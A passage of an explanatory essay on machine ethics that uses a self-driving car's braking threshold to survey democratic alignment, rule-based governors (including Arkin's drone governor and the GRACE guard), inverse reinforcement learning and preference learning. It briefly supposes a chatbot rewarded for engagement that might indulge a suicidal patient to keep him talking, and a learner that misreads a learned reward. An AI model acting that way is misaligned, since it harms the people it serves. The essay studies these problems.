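Every needless stop jolts the passengers and endangers both them and the driver behind. The pedestrian bears most of *L*. Because a manufacturer sells cars to passengers rather than pedestrians, it has a commercial reason to set *L* too low, which would hurt pedestrians most.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, separate the technical problem of getting values into a machine from the normative problem of deciding which values it should have. They divide answers to the normative problem into "epistocratic" ones, which rely on ethical theories or experts, and "democratic" ones, which rely on the people affected. Training a machine on thousands of human judgements is a technique for putting values in, and the approach can still be epistocratic if all the judgements come from experts.

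In practice, developers often leave the choice unstated. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 language technology papers about making AI systems behave in socially desirable ways. Annotators labelled each paper with the behaviour it aimed at, and the most common label was "underspecified". The papers often didn't define whose values the system should follow, and seldom gave a theoretical reason for their choices. Seventy-five of them treated the task as satisfying people's preferences, and Dönmez and Falenska think the availability of preference data has shaped this approach. These papers concern language, but a car maker could just as easily choose an *L* for braking because the data for it were available.

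Experts would at least have to give reasons, but they disagree too. Steingrüber and Baum point out that a machine's instructions have to combine moral, legal and social considerations, so the right *L* isn't a purely moral matter. Somebody has to list the relevant reasons, judge how strong each one is and combine them. Two experts could agree that a hard stop is dangerous, discourteous and sometimes illegal, and still disagree about how much each of these counts against a 2% chance of killing someone.

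### When the designer isn't sure

Disagreement among reasonable people is evidence that any of them may be wrong. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that designers should be uncertain about what is right, whether there is a moral truth, whether it is the same for everyone, and whether anyone can discover it.

Suppose an engineer thinks it 90% likely that the right value of *L* is 20 and 10% likely that it is 1000. One policy is to act on the more likely view, so the car uses *L* = 20 and drives on at 2%. Another is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the shape, and average. The average is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1000 = 118, which makes the expected loss of driving on 2.36, so the car brakes. Averaging favours braking whenever the engineer is more than about 3% confident in the higher figure.

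Averaging seems the more reasonable policy here, since it takes account of how much is at stake if the favoured view is wrong. But it assumes that a hard stop is equally bad on both views, so that the two values of *L* are on the same scale. Some views can't be put on that scale, such as the view that one must never trade lives against inconvenience. Averaging also gives extreme views too much influence. If the engineer gives a one-in-a-million chance to the view that *L* is a billion, that view alone adds 1000 to the average, and the car will brake at a probability of 0.1%. And if there is no moral truth about *L*, it is hard to see what the 10% was a probability of.

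### Voting on *L*

Steingrüber and Baum say that moral uncertainty leaves a gap in justification. If we knew the correct value of *L*, we could justify the car's behaviour by showing that the value was correct. Since we don't, the democratic proposal justifies the behaviour politically instead, on the grounds that the people affected had a say.

One argument for this is that a vote will produce better decisions. People may know their own interests better than experts do, although Steingrüber and Baum note that voters sometimes seem to vote against their interests. Another argument is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of three voters is right 65% of the time and the majority of 101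 about 98% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Voters who watch the same news report about a crash don't judge independently. Experts voting among themselves could also claim the same benefit. And the theorem assumes that there is a correct answer to vote on, which was part of the uncertainty.

The other argument is that imposing values on people is wrong even if the results are good. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version of this argument is about coercion. It requires that a machine's values can coerce people, that this coercion would be illegitimate, that a democratic decision would make it legitimate, and that experts couldn't make it legitimate in some other way. The argument seems stronger for pedestrians than for buyers. A buyer who dislikes a car's *L* can choose another car, unless one company makes them all,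 but a pedestrian can't choose which cars drive past.

A vote also needs a way to combine the answers. Suppose five people think *L* should be 10, 20, 30, 1000 and 1000. The average is 412, so the car brakes at 2%, but the middle value is 30, so using that instead makes the car drive on. If the same people are asked for thresholds, they answer 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 0.1% and 0.1%. These average 3.7%, and the car again drives on. Whoever chooses between losses and thresholds, and between the average and the middle value, can therefore decide whether the car brakes without anyone changing their opinion.

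Steingrüber and Baum suspect that neither experts nor voters are enough alone, and suggest combining them, with safeguards against monopoly. For example, the public might say which considerations matter, and experts might add any the public missed or veto some. It would be easier to get a range of defensible values for our car this way than a single value.

Resnik and Hosseini add a third category, "debatable alignment", to alignment and misalignment. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Resnik & Hosseini on Debatable Alignment* (2026), they want people to remain responsible for important decisions and to discuss machines' values openly. When a car has one second to brake, people have to make the decision and discuss the values before the journey. Publishing *L* would let pedestrians object to the number before an accident.

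## Rules that tie perceived facts to duties

Many designers would rather write a rule than decide how many hard stops are acceptable to prevent one collision. An example is "if the probability of a person within 40 metres exceeds 1%, brake hard". The car can use its sensors to check whether the "if" part is true, but the rule as a whole is the value premise.

The car can apply such a rule only if its software reports everything that the "if" part mentions. Probabilities and distances are easy to supply, but some rules require more. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, consider a system that decides whether to take control of a car from its driver. Its inputs are five "ethically relevant features": preventing a collision, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people.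 Each possible action gets a positive or negative whole number for each feature. In one case there is a person in front of the car, and the driver can't change lanes and hasn't begun to brake. Taking control scores 1 for preventing harm and −1 for autonomy, and leaving the driver alone scores the reverse. The right answer in this case is to take control. A learning program worked out a general rule from six cases on which the Andersons expect ethicists to agree. Under one clause of that rule, an action is preferable if it scores at least one point higher on preventing harm.

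Cameras do not measure harm in points, so their reports have to be graded first. Under the rule, the machine takes control from the driver if a 2% chance that a person is present is graded as one point of harm, but not if it is graded as zero. This moves the threshold from the rule to the grading of its inputs, where it is harder to find.

A rule based on six cases also has gaps. Suppose the driver is about to hit a bale of hay and nobody is in danger. One clause ranks taking control higher because it does better at preventing a collision, but another clause, which doesn't mention collisions, ranks leaving the driver alone higher. The rule therefore ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine the rule, and one more case would probably fix this fault once somebody noticed it.

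### Deriving a factual test from a principle

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, start from ethical principles instead of verdicts on cases. They call their method a hybrid, because the principles come from moral philosophy and the facts come from observation, which may include machine learning. The method applies to "action plans", which have the form

C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a)

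Here *a* is an agent, C(a) is the agent's list of reasons and A(a) is the action. The arrow means that the agent regards the reasons as justifying the action, not that the reasons entail it. For a driverless vehicle, the agent is whoever designed the software.

The first of their three principles is generalization. An agent's reasons must still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acts in the same way. In quantified modal logic, which adds symbols for "every" and for kinds of possibility to ordinary logic, the principle requires that

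◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

The symbol ∀x means "for every agent *x*" and ∧ means "and". P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that". So agent *a* must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while *a*'s own reasons still hold and *a* still acts on them.

An ambulance might have the plan "if siren and lights would get us there sooner, use them". The formula turns this plan into a "test proposition": it is rational to believe that siren and lights would still save time if all ambulances used them on every trip, emergency or not. If a study finds that most drivers would then start to ignore sirens, the test proposition is false and the plan is unethical.

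*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) points out a loophole. A designer could replace the plan with hundreds of narrow ones, such as "for a non-emergency trip from X to Y between 9 and 10 a.m., use the siren on route Z if it saves time". Each would pass the test because it applies too rarely for other drivers to change their habits. The test works only if the "if" part states the real reason, here saving time, in full generality. An earlier paper by Hooker and Kim, *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, leaves finding that general reason to people. The code alone doesn't settle it, since the same instruction can serve several purposes.

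The principle of utility requires that the action do at least as much good, on balance and for everyone affected, as any available alternative A′ that passes the other two principles:

u(C(a), A(a)) ≥ u(C(a), A′(a))

Suppose a self-driving car could join a main road from a side street without waiting for a gap. In some parts of the world drivers expect this and make room, but in others nobody expects it. There, pulling out may cause a crash, so waiting has the higher expected utility. What local drivers consider acceptable therefore determines whether the car should pull out. Their opinion matters because it is evidence of what will happen, and doesn't by itself make pulling out right or wrong.

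Kim and colleagues add up everyone's utility, but note that one could instead make the worst-off person as well off as possible. The formula also needs a utility function, and the survey of drivers doesn't determine how much worse a broken leg is than a minute's delay.

### Braking with a car close behind

The principle of autonomy forbids an action plan that the agent must rationally believe to be inconsistent with someone else's ethical action plan, unless that person has given informed consent. Two plans are consistent if the agent can rationally believe that both actions could happen, or that the reasons for them could never apply together. For example, you may pull a man out of the path of a car he hasn't seen. He planned to cross if no cars were coming, and you plan to stop him if one is, so the reasons for the two plans can't both apply.

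In an example close to our own, a pedestrian dashes in front of a fast-moving car while another car follows closely behind. Kim and colleagues test braking first. It passes because the driver can rationally believe that braking is compatible with the plans of the motorist behind, who might avoid a crash, even if this is improbable. Failing to brake violates the pedestrian's autonomy, because the driver can't rationally believe that it is compatible with the pedestrian's plans, all of which require being alive and uninjured. The driver should therefore brake, and doesn't need to consult the other principles because only one option is left.

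The conclusion is plausible, but the test ignores how likely each harm is. Braking would still pass if it had a 90% chance of killing the motorist behind, and the driver would still have to brake. Our car has the opposite problem. The shape is probably a bin bag, so the designer can rationally believe that driving on at 2% would interfere with nobody's plans, and driving on passes. Braking passes too, so the choice falls to the principle of utility. Applying that principle again requires *L*, the number that compares a hard stop with a death.

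### Why the method respects Hume's law

Written out, the argument about the ambulance is short:

1. An action plan is ethical only if its test proposition is true.
2. The test proposition for this plan is false, because drivers would come to ignore the siren.
3. Therefore the plan is unethical.

Line 1 is the value premise. Observation supports only line 2, so Kim and colleagues say that learning from data does "none of the normative work". They object to learning values from people's behaviour, partly because so much of it is biased. Line 2 isn't entirely factual, since it depends on what somebody can *rationally* believe, and rationality is a standard too. But it is a standard for beliefs, and people who disagree about ethics can usually agree about whether drivers would ignore a siren that never stopped.

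Line 1 needs a defence. Kim and colleagues say they don't attempt a full one, but they sketch one based on the idea that reasons are universal. If being in a hurry justifies my using the siren, it justifies anyone in a hurry using it. Hooker and Kim go further in their 2019 paper, arguing that reasons which fail the ethical tests are incoherent, that behaviour without coherent reasons isn't really action, and that a truly autonomous machine would therefore have to be ethical.

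If this argument works, any agent that can act for reasons is already committed to the value premise, and designers don't have to choose it. An egoist will reply that using the siren is justified because it gets *him* to his appointment, and that he never claimed the same for anyone else. It isn't obvious that he contradicts himself. The hybrid method can still be used if the egoist is right, because it works with any principle that implies a factual test, including one that a designer adopts for other reasons.

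### Defaults, priorities and a patient in danger

Duties often conflict, and rules without exceptions handle those conflicts poorly. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose a design in which rules can give way to one another. GRACE, short for "Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt", adds two parts around an existing AI agent. A "moral module" determines which kinds of action are permissible. The agent then proposes the step that best serves its task, and a "guard" blocks the step if it doesn't belong to a permissible kind. Because the moral module specifies kinds of action, such as "report the risk of harm", and the agent proposes specific steps, such as dialling a number, the guard has to determine whether dialling that number counts as reporting the risk.

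The moral module contains "defaults", each linking something the system can observe to a kind of action it favours. A default holds unless a higher-ranking one defeats it. The example in the paper is a hypothetical chatbot therapist that starts with two:

- If X is private information about the patient, protect X.
- If the patient expresses the wish X, follow X.

Suppose a chatbot has two defaults, to keep private information secret and to follow the patient's wishes, and the second ranks higher. If a patient asks the chatbot to send his diagnosis to his sister, the defaults conflict, and the ranking favours sending it. The defaults and their ranking are value premises. The software has to establish from the message that a diagnosis is private and that the patient really made the request.

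A patient tells the chatbot that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. He hasn't asked for anything, so the default about wishes doesn't apply. But his location is private, and the chatbot is only permitted to protect it, so it does nothing, not even tell an ambulance where to find him.

GRACE relies on a "moral advisor" to correct such failures. This may be a human overseer, a committee of experts or some agreed code. The advisor reports what the system did, what it should have done and why. Here the advisor objects that the chatbot should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module adds this rule as a third default and ranks it above privacy, the only default that had applied.

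The next message is the same except that the patient adds, "please do not intervene". All three defaults now apply. Reporting the danger outranks privacy, but nobody has ranked it against respecting the patient's wish, so the moral module permits either and leaves the choice to the agent. Jahn and colleagues suggest that the agent might consider its therapeutic goal, the real risk to the patient or the chance that an intervention would succeed. In their version the agent decides to phone for help, and the guard would stop the call if it weren't to an emergency number.

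Anyone can read these defaults and object to them, which is an advantage over a single network that mixes the agent's goals with its ethical constraints. But the part of the system built to pursue goals still decides the hardest question in the example, whether to override a suicidal man's wishes. If the chatbot's developer rewarded it for long conversations, it might respect his wish to keep him talking. The new default also applies only when harm is *sufficiently* foreseeable, so the software must distinguish a threat from a figure of speech, and the advisor must decide how much doubt is acceptable. Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept versions, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, but leave tests of the design's reliability to future work.

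### What a program may do when no rule applies

No rule forbade the chatbot to do nothing, but this does not prove that doing nothing was permitted. The maxim that whatever is not forbidden is permitted is a truth of logic if "forbidden" means that the action really is wrong. In a computer program, however, "not forbidden" usually means only that the program searched its rules and found no ban.

Such a program needs an extra line to turn that failure into a permission. Governatori (2024), in *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable*, writes it roughly as

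permitted(X) ← not obligatory(not X)

X is permitted if the program can't derive a duty to refrain from X. Governatori calls this a "weak" permission, as opposed to a "strong" one, which comes from a rule that expressly allows X.

The absence of a rule about foreseeable harm is a fact about the file. "The chatbot may do nothing" is a normative statement, and by Russell's test it doesn't follow from that fact, since on some ideals the chatbot ought to call an ambulance. The extra line that allows this inference is therefore a value premise, though it looks like a technical detail. Adding it amounts to assuming that the designers thought of every duty, and in the patient's case they hadn't.

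Suppose our car has rules about people, lanes and speed limits, but none about animals. A dog walks into the road. The car's detector classifies it as a dog with 99% confidence and detects no people. The program finds no duty not to drive on, so it treats driving on as permitted and runs the dog over, even though nobody decided to permit this.

The opposite maxim, that whatever is not expressly permitted is forbidden, is safer for a machine that can refuse to act, but it doesn't help the car. If no rule mentions dogs, neither braking nor driving on is expressly permitted, but the car has to do one or the other. It needs a fallback, such as braking for any solid object the rules don't mention. Choosing a fallback means comparing the harm of needless stops with the harm of hitting unlisted objects.

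Lawyers have long treated the first maxim as optional for a legal system. Verenich, in *The Gaps in Legal Systems*, calls a system closed if it endorses the maxim and open if it doesn't. Open systems could not exist if logic required the maxim.

The hybrid method has a similar gap. Kim and colleagues present their three principles as necessary conditions and don't claim that the list is complete. A plan that fails any of the three tests is therefore unethical, but a plan that passes them all may still be unethical. A designer who lets the car carry out any plan that passes is relying on the maxim without stating it.

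The maxim causes more trouble when rules conflict. In 2019 the Italian government banned the rescue ship Sea-Watch 3 from rescuing migrants in waters off the Italian coast, although maritime law requires a ship to help a vessel in distress nearby. Governatori adds a third rule, that a ship permitted not to help must alert the authorities and keep clear. Suppose a program can't resolve the conflict between the first two rules, so it derives neither a duty to help nor a duty not to help. If the lack of a derived duty to help counts as permission not to help, the third rule applies and the ship must leave people in danger. If the conflict creates no such permission, the third rule doesn't apply and the ship may stay.

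Governatori proves that several standard methods of drawing conclusions from such programs don't produce the permission. One method keeps only conclusions that hold under every consistent way of settling the conflict. The ship must help under one and must not help under the other, so no permission holds under both. A programmer who picks this method for technical reasons also takes a position on what the ship should do. The rules lacked a priority, which an Italian court supplied in the real case by ruling that maritime law prevailed.

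### An "ethical governor" for armed drones

The laws of war are a natural test for this approach because they are written down and soldiers are supposed to follow them. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype for a simulated drone. The governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits, sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that would carry it out.

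The governor turns sensor data and mission information into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It then consults a list of prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and a list of obligations to attack, which come from the rules of engagement. The drone may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. It therefore holds its fire when the rules don't cover a target.

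If an attack gets this far, the governor searches for the combination of weapon and release point that destroys the target with the least collateral damage. A table sets how much collateral damage is acceptable at each of five levels of military necessity, from none at the lowest to a great deal at the highest. Arkin and colleagues say that the values are purely hypothetical, but a real system would need such a table, and whoever filled it in would have to decide how many bystanders could be killed to destroy a convoy.

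In one simulation, the drone detects enemy soldiers at a funeral. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocks the attack. In another, a convoy is between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor rejects release points that would damage either building and selects one that may kill the people in the taxi.

These simulations show that the program applies its rules correctly to the statements it receives, but not that a drone could produce those statements. The design assumes that sensors will one day reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians despite the confusion of battle, and it compares the certainty of each identification with a threshold that people set before each mission. Arkin later told Hyman that he didn't know whether the US Defense Department meant to use the architecture, and told Robohub that his group had developed a version of the governor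 for health care.

### Three difficulties with following the law

Arkin, in a book also published in 2009, argued that such weapons needn't be perfect to be justified. Soldiers often break the laws of war, sometimes out of fear or anger, and a robot that broke them less often would save lives. Schieman (2022), who teaches at the US Military Academy, thinks it would be hard to find a better moral reason for building lethal autonomous weapon systems, the "LAWS" of his title, *LAWS and the Law*. But he also thinks people underestimate how difficult it is to follow a law, because they do it so easily themselves.

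Rules differ in how much interpretation they require. "If the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right" requires none, while "Treat people with respect" applies to countless situations without describing any of them. Rules can also command, forbid or permit, and the law contains all three at every level of generality. The governor has two kinds of constraint. A ban on attacking near cemeteries fits well enough once somebody has decided how many metres count as near, but a duty to treat prisoners humanely would be harder to fit.

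The meaning of legal words also depends on context. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires armed forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. This rule can require a great deal or almost nothing, depending on how strictly one reads "reasonable". What people consider reasonable depends on social norms, which vary between communities. A programmer who replaces the word with a number makes the rule usable, but also decides how demanding it is.

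Finally, laws have to be read together, a problem Schieman calls "global reasoning". The Hague Regulations of 1907 prohibit killing or wounding an enemy "treacherously". Lawyers generally read this as a ban on assassination, which nobody could learn from the sentence alone. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. In some campaigns, local rules of engagement have allowed soldiers to fire on unmarked vehicles, even ones that seemed to be carrying the wounded, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons. An unmarked vehicle carrying the wounded does the work that the legal protection exists for, even though it lacks the required mark. Deciding how to treat one requires knowing the purpose of both rules and what has been happening on that road.

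Schieman has some sympathy with the view that a weapon needn't understand the law as long as it behaves lawfully, but worries about machines trained only on examples of lawful conduct. Such a machine might learn never to target civilians, or it might learn not to target them *other things being equal*, and its behaviour could look the same until other things weren't equal. Schieman also doubts that learned systems can cope with cases unlike those in their training. Language models have since become far better at discussing unfamiliar cases, so the shifting meaning of "reasonable" is less of a technical obstacle than it was, but this doesn't settle which interpretation of the word a weapon ought to apply.

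### Keeping written rules for easy cases

*A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* replies to such doubts with two reasons for designing machines around explicit principles. People can predict what these machines will do and examine how they reached their decisions. The main objection the paper considers, drawn from the philosopher Julia Annas's work on virtue, is that following ethical instructions as one follows a computer manual is not the same as being wise. A doctor who must choose which patient to treat first needs experience and judgement, and we would rightly distrust one who looked up the answer.

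The paper accepts much of this objection but replies that it counts only against machines meant to have ethical wisdom or handle difficult decisions. When ethical questions have fairly uncontroversial answers, a machine only has to reach those answers reliably, and explicit principles are the better choice for that. People can decide the hard cases themselves. If principles conflict, designers can weight them differently, based on their own intuitions and experience, much as people do when their duties conflict.

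This is a sensible reply, but making it means conceding most of what Schieman wanted. Whether to bomb a convoy beside a hospital is controversial. The promised predictability also depends on perception. We know what the car will do if it detects a person, but not whether it will detect one in the rain.

The car may also meet easy and hard cases on the same journey. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists have reached no consensus. Hooker and Kim answered in their earlier paper that a machine may have to choose anyway, because not choosing is itself a choice. This applies to the car, so the people who write its rules have to settle its hard cases beforehand, as they do when they choose *L*.

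## Learning values from behaviour and reward

If a car maker can't decide how many hard stops to accept to prevent one collision, it could let the car learn the number from people. Engineers can record what people do and infer what they seem to want, or show people pairs of results and ask which is better. Either way, the machine collects only facts about people, as Boyles says of bottom-up systems, so the value premise has to come from the learning method.

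### From journeys to a reward function

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. It works well for chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, but nobody has a score like that for cleaning a table. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with what a person does and looks for the reward function the person seems to be pursuing.

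In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey this method and an older one from economics that uses nearly the same mathematics. The largest practical use they know of is in Google Maps. Engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to capture how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. This improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

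The data are pairs of situations and actions, such as "at this junction, she turned left". The method also needs a model of where each action leads, which is descriptive too. To infer a reward function from these, it relies on the psychological assumption that, apart from some random variation, people choose whatever maximises their expected reward given their beliefs. The value premise is that the machine ought to pursue the reward function that best explains what people did.

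A machine that copies people's actions needs no assumptions about rewards, but it has little guidance in situations those people never faced. Denmark has long had a very high tax on new cars and has hardly varied it, so past behaviour alone couldn't show what Danes would do if the tax fell. Economists estimated what Danish car owners wanted and used that to predict how they would respond.

Suppose we want to learn *L*, the number of hard stops that are as bad as hitting one person, from a human driver. A common assumption, called noisy or Boltzmann rationality, is that people usually choose the better action and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. When the chance of a person ahead is *p*, the driver then brakes with probability

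P(brake) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*pL* − 1)))

The number *k* sets how consistent the driver is. If *k* is 1 and the driver brakes in 88% of cases at *p* = 2%, then *L* is about 150. If *k* is 0.5, the same behaviour gives an *L* of about 250, because a less consistent driver must care more about pedestrians to brake that often. Watching the driver at other values of *p* would determine *k*, if the formula is right.

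However long we watched the driver, we could not separate their values from a mistaken belief. The formula contains only the product of *p* and *L*, so a driver who thinks every probability is twice what it is and has an *L* of 75 brakes exactly as often as one with accurate estimates and an *L* of 150. The difference matters for our car because its estimates are accurate. When the chance of a person ahead is 1%, it should brake if *L* is 150 and drive on if *L* is 75.

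Even if the driver's beliefs are correct, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward function could give the driver ten points for entering a town and take them away on leaving. If later points count as much as earlier ones, this bonus changes the total for every route between the same two places by the same amount, so the driver's choices stay the same and no record of journeys can reveal it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result that behaviour identifies a reward function except for bonuses of this kind. Analysts get a single answer by adopting a convention, such as fixing the reward of one action at zero.

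The method also returns an answer when its assumptions are false. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the standard model can fit any pattern of behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. If the person doesn't choose as the model assumes, the resulting reward function is still well defined, but it may not be the person's own. So a perfect fit is no evidence that the method has found what the person wants.

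People also learn while we watch them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that a learner's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero. From such a learner's behaviour we can infer the preferred action in each situation, but in general not how much worse the others are. If a driver comes to brake at 2%, we could infer that *L* is above 50, but not how far above. We could infer more by assuming noisy rationality, but that is an odd assumption to make about a learner, who would have to know exactly how good each action is to make errors in exactly the right proportions.

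### Learning from comparisons

Developers of language models more often ask people to compare results. In the common method, which Paul Christiano and colleagues set out in 2017, a rater sees two short sequences of behaviour, *h* and *h*′, and picks one. Each item of data consists of the two sequences and the rater's choice. The method then looks for rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, on the assumption that

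P(rater picks *h*) = σ(total reward in *h* − total reward in *h*′)

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). If 73% of raters prefer a clip in which the car brakes to one in which it drives on, the braking clip gets a total reward about 1 higher. Engineers then train the machine to collect as much of this reward as it can.

The value premise is that the machine ought to do what scores well with the raters. The score is meaningful only if each click also measures how good the sequence is. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, points out that a click may come from a deep ethical commitment, a passing whim, a wish to conform, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence the system's future behaviour, and that the record looks the same in every case. Social scientists distinguish abstract values, such as equality, from the norms that apply in a particular setting and from judgements of right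 and wrong. Dönmez and Falenska found that papers which treat alignment as satisfying preferences typically model all of these only indirectly, through the ratings.

The formula also assumes that raters judge a sequence only by what happens in it. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables better, her assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

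Marklund and colleagues prove that the common method can get this wrong however much data it has. Suppose raters compare single steps and prefer the one that leads to the better future. With unlimited data linking all the possible states, the learned reward for each state equals its long-run value plus a constant. The method therefore treats every state that is a means to a good outcome as if it were good in itself. In their example, a machine must pass through a slightly unpleasant state to reach a very good one, and can't reach the good one often. Trained on the learned reward, it stays in the unpleasant state forever, which is the worst thing it could do. The example has only three states, and Marklund and colleagues expect the confusion of means and ends to be less clear-cut in real systems.

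### The man who always takes the coast road

A man can drive to work by the coast road (A) or the motorway (B), and he always takes the coast road. His new car wants for nothing except an instruction about which road he would like it to take. There are at least three ways to explain his behaviour:

| Explanation | How he chooses | Reward for coast road | Reward for motorway | Road the car should take |
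|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the road with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Coast road |
| Perverse | Takes the road with the lower reward | 0 | 1 | Motorway |
| Creature of habit | Takes the coast road whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Either |

All three explanations predict that he will take the coast road every day from now on, so another year of observation won't show which is right. Asking him may not help either, because his answer is more behaviour, open to the same three explanations. If he says he loves the sea, he may be telling the truth, saying the opposite of what he feels, or speaking out of habit.

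Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They divide a person into a reward function *R* and a "planner" *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. They show that for every π and every *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π, because a planner can produce π whatever reward function it receives, as the creature of habit does.

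In their theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Even then, any reward function remains possible, so observing more behaviour would not narrow the options.

Hedging can't guarantee that the machine avoids serious harm, either. If it always takes the coast road, it gets the worst possible result whenever the man is perverse. If it tosses a coin each morning, its expected loss is half of that, whichever road he prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that no strategy can guarantee a lower expected loss.

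### Why the simplest explanation isn't always the right one

Scientists also have many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. For the man and his car, the programs might be:

- pick the road with the higher number; coast 1, motorway 0
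- pick the road with the lower number; coast 0, motorway 1
- take the coast road; coast 0, motorway 0

The rational and perverse programs are the same length, and the program for habit is slightly shorter. If simplicity favours any of these explanations, it favours habit, in which case the man doesn't care.

The same thing happens with a whole person. Adding a few symbols to the shortest program that produces all of somebody's behaviour makes it describe a creature of habit who does all this and wants nothing. Adding a few different symbols makes it describe a person whose only desire, at every moment, is to do exactly what they are doing. Every pair of planner and reward function, including the correct pair, also has a counterpart with both signs reversed, which describes someone who wants the opposite and always fails to get it. The reversal takes almost no extra code. Counting a program's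 running time as well as its length doesn't change these results much.

Program length depends on the programming language, so one could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest, but only if one already knew that explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the correct explanation is probably much more complex than these degenerate ones, because it has to specify every human bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this part of the argument only as a conjecture, and it is weaker because any program that reproduces a person's behaviour has to reproduce these oddities, and so has to be complex too. Even if the shortest such program does write down the person's desires and way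 of reasoning, the version with both signs reversed would be almost as short, so simplicity would give hardly any reason to reject it.

A physicist can also reverse two signs in a theory without changing its predictions, which does no harm because the physicist uses the whole theory. The car uses only half of its theory of the man. It keeps the reward function and discards the planner to avoid copying his mistakes. If the signs of both are reversed, the two together still predict his behaviour, but the reward function alone makes the car pursue the opposite of what he wants. Choosing the simplest theory can therefore work well for predicting what people will do and still be a poor way to decide what to do for them.

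### What counts as a mistake

To choose among the explanations, the car needs an assumption such as "people usually pick what they prefer". Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, because it sets what counts as approximately rational behaviour and can't be deduced from observations alone. People routinely make such assumptions and often agree about what their neighbours want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that we didn't learn from observation.

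The assumption that people usually pick what they prefer rules out someone who consistently acts against his own preferences, but most of us are irrational in more ordinary ways. Suppose a man who has been trying to give up smoking for ten years still lights a cigarette every morning. If the machine's model treats his errors as random, it will infer that he wants to smoke, because random errors would not lead to the same choice every morning for years. If the model assumes that he gives too much weight to the next five minutes, it may infer that he wants to stop. This second assumption treats his smoking as a mistake and his resolutions as his real preference. Somebody else might think that he enjoys smoking and makes resolutions to please his wife.

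People don't agree on a standard of rationality that would settle such cases. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a well-known lottery puzzle. The participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is only partly an instance of Hume's problem, though they describe it as one. Whether the man likes the coast road seems to be a fact about him, like Fischer's wish to checkmate Botvinnik. One of their own examples supports this. Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls, matching his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have guessed from his confidence that she will lose, and hope to flatter him by letting him win. Her action is the same either way. But if we could read the procedure in her head and knew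 what its parts stood for, we could see whether she had calculated from the cards or from Bob's manner.

Part of the problem the theorem identifies is that behaviour doesn't fully reveal what is in people's minds, and better psychology might narrow that gap. The rest is closer to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Even if we knew everything that goes on in the smoker's head, we would still have to decide whether to help him follow his craving or his resolution.

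*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews results showing that a wrong model of human behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward function. In some settings with continuous actions, such as steering, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Researchers can instead learn the model from data, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a 2019 attempt to do this faced significant practical challenges.

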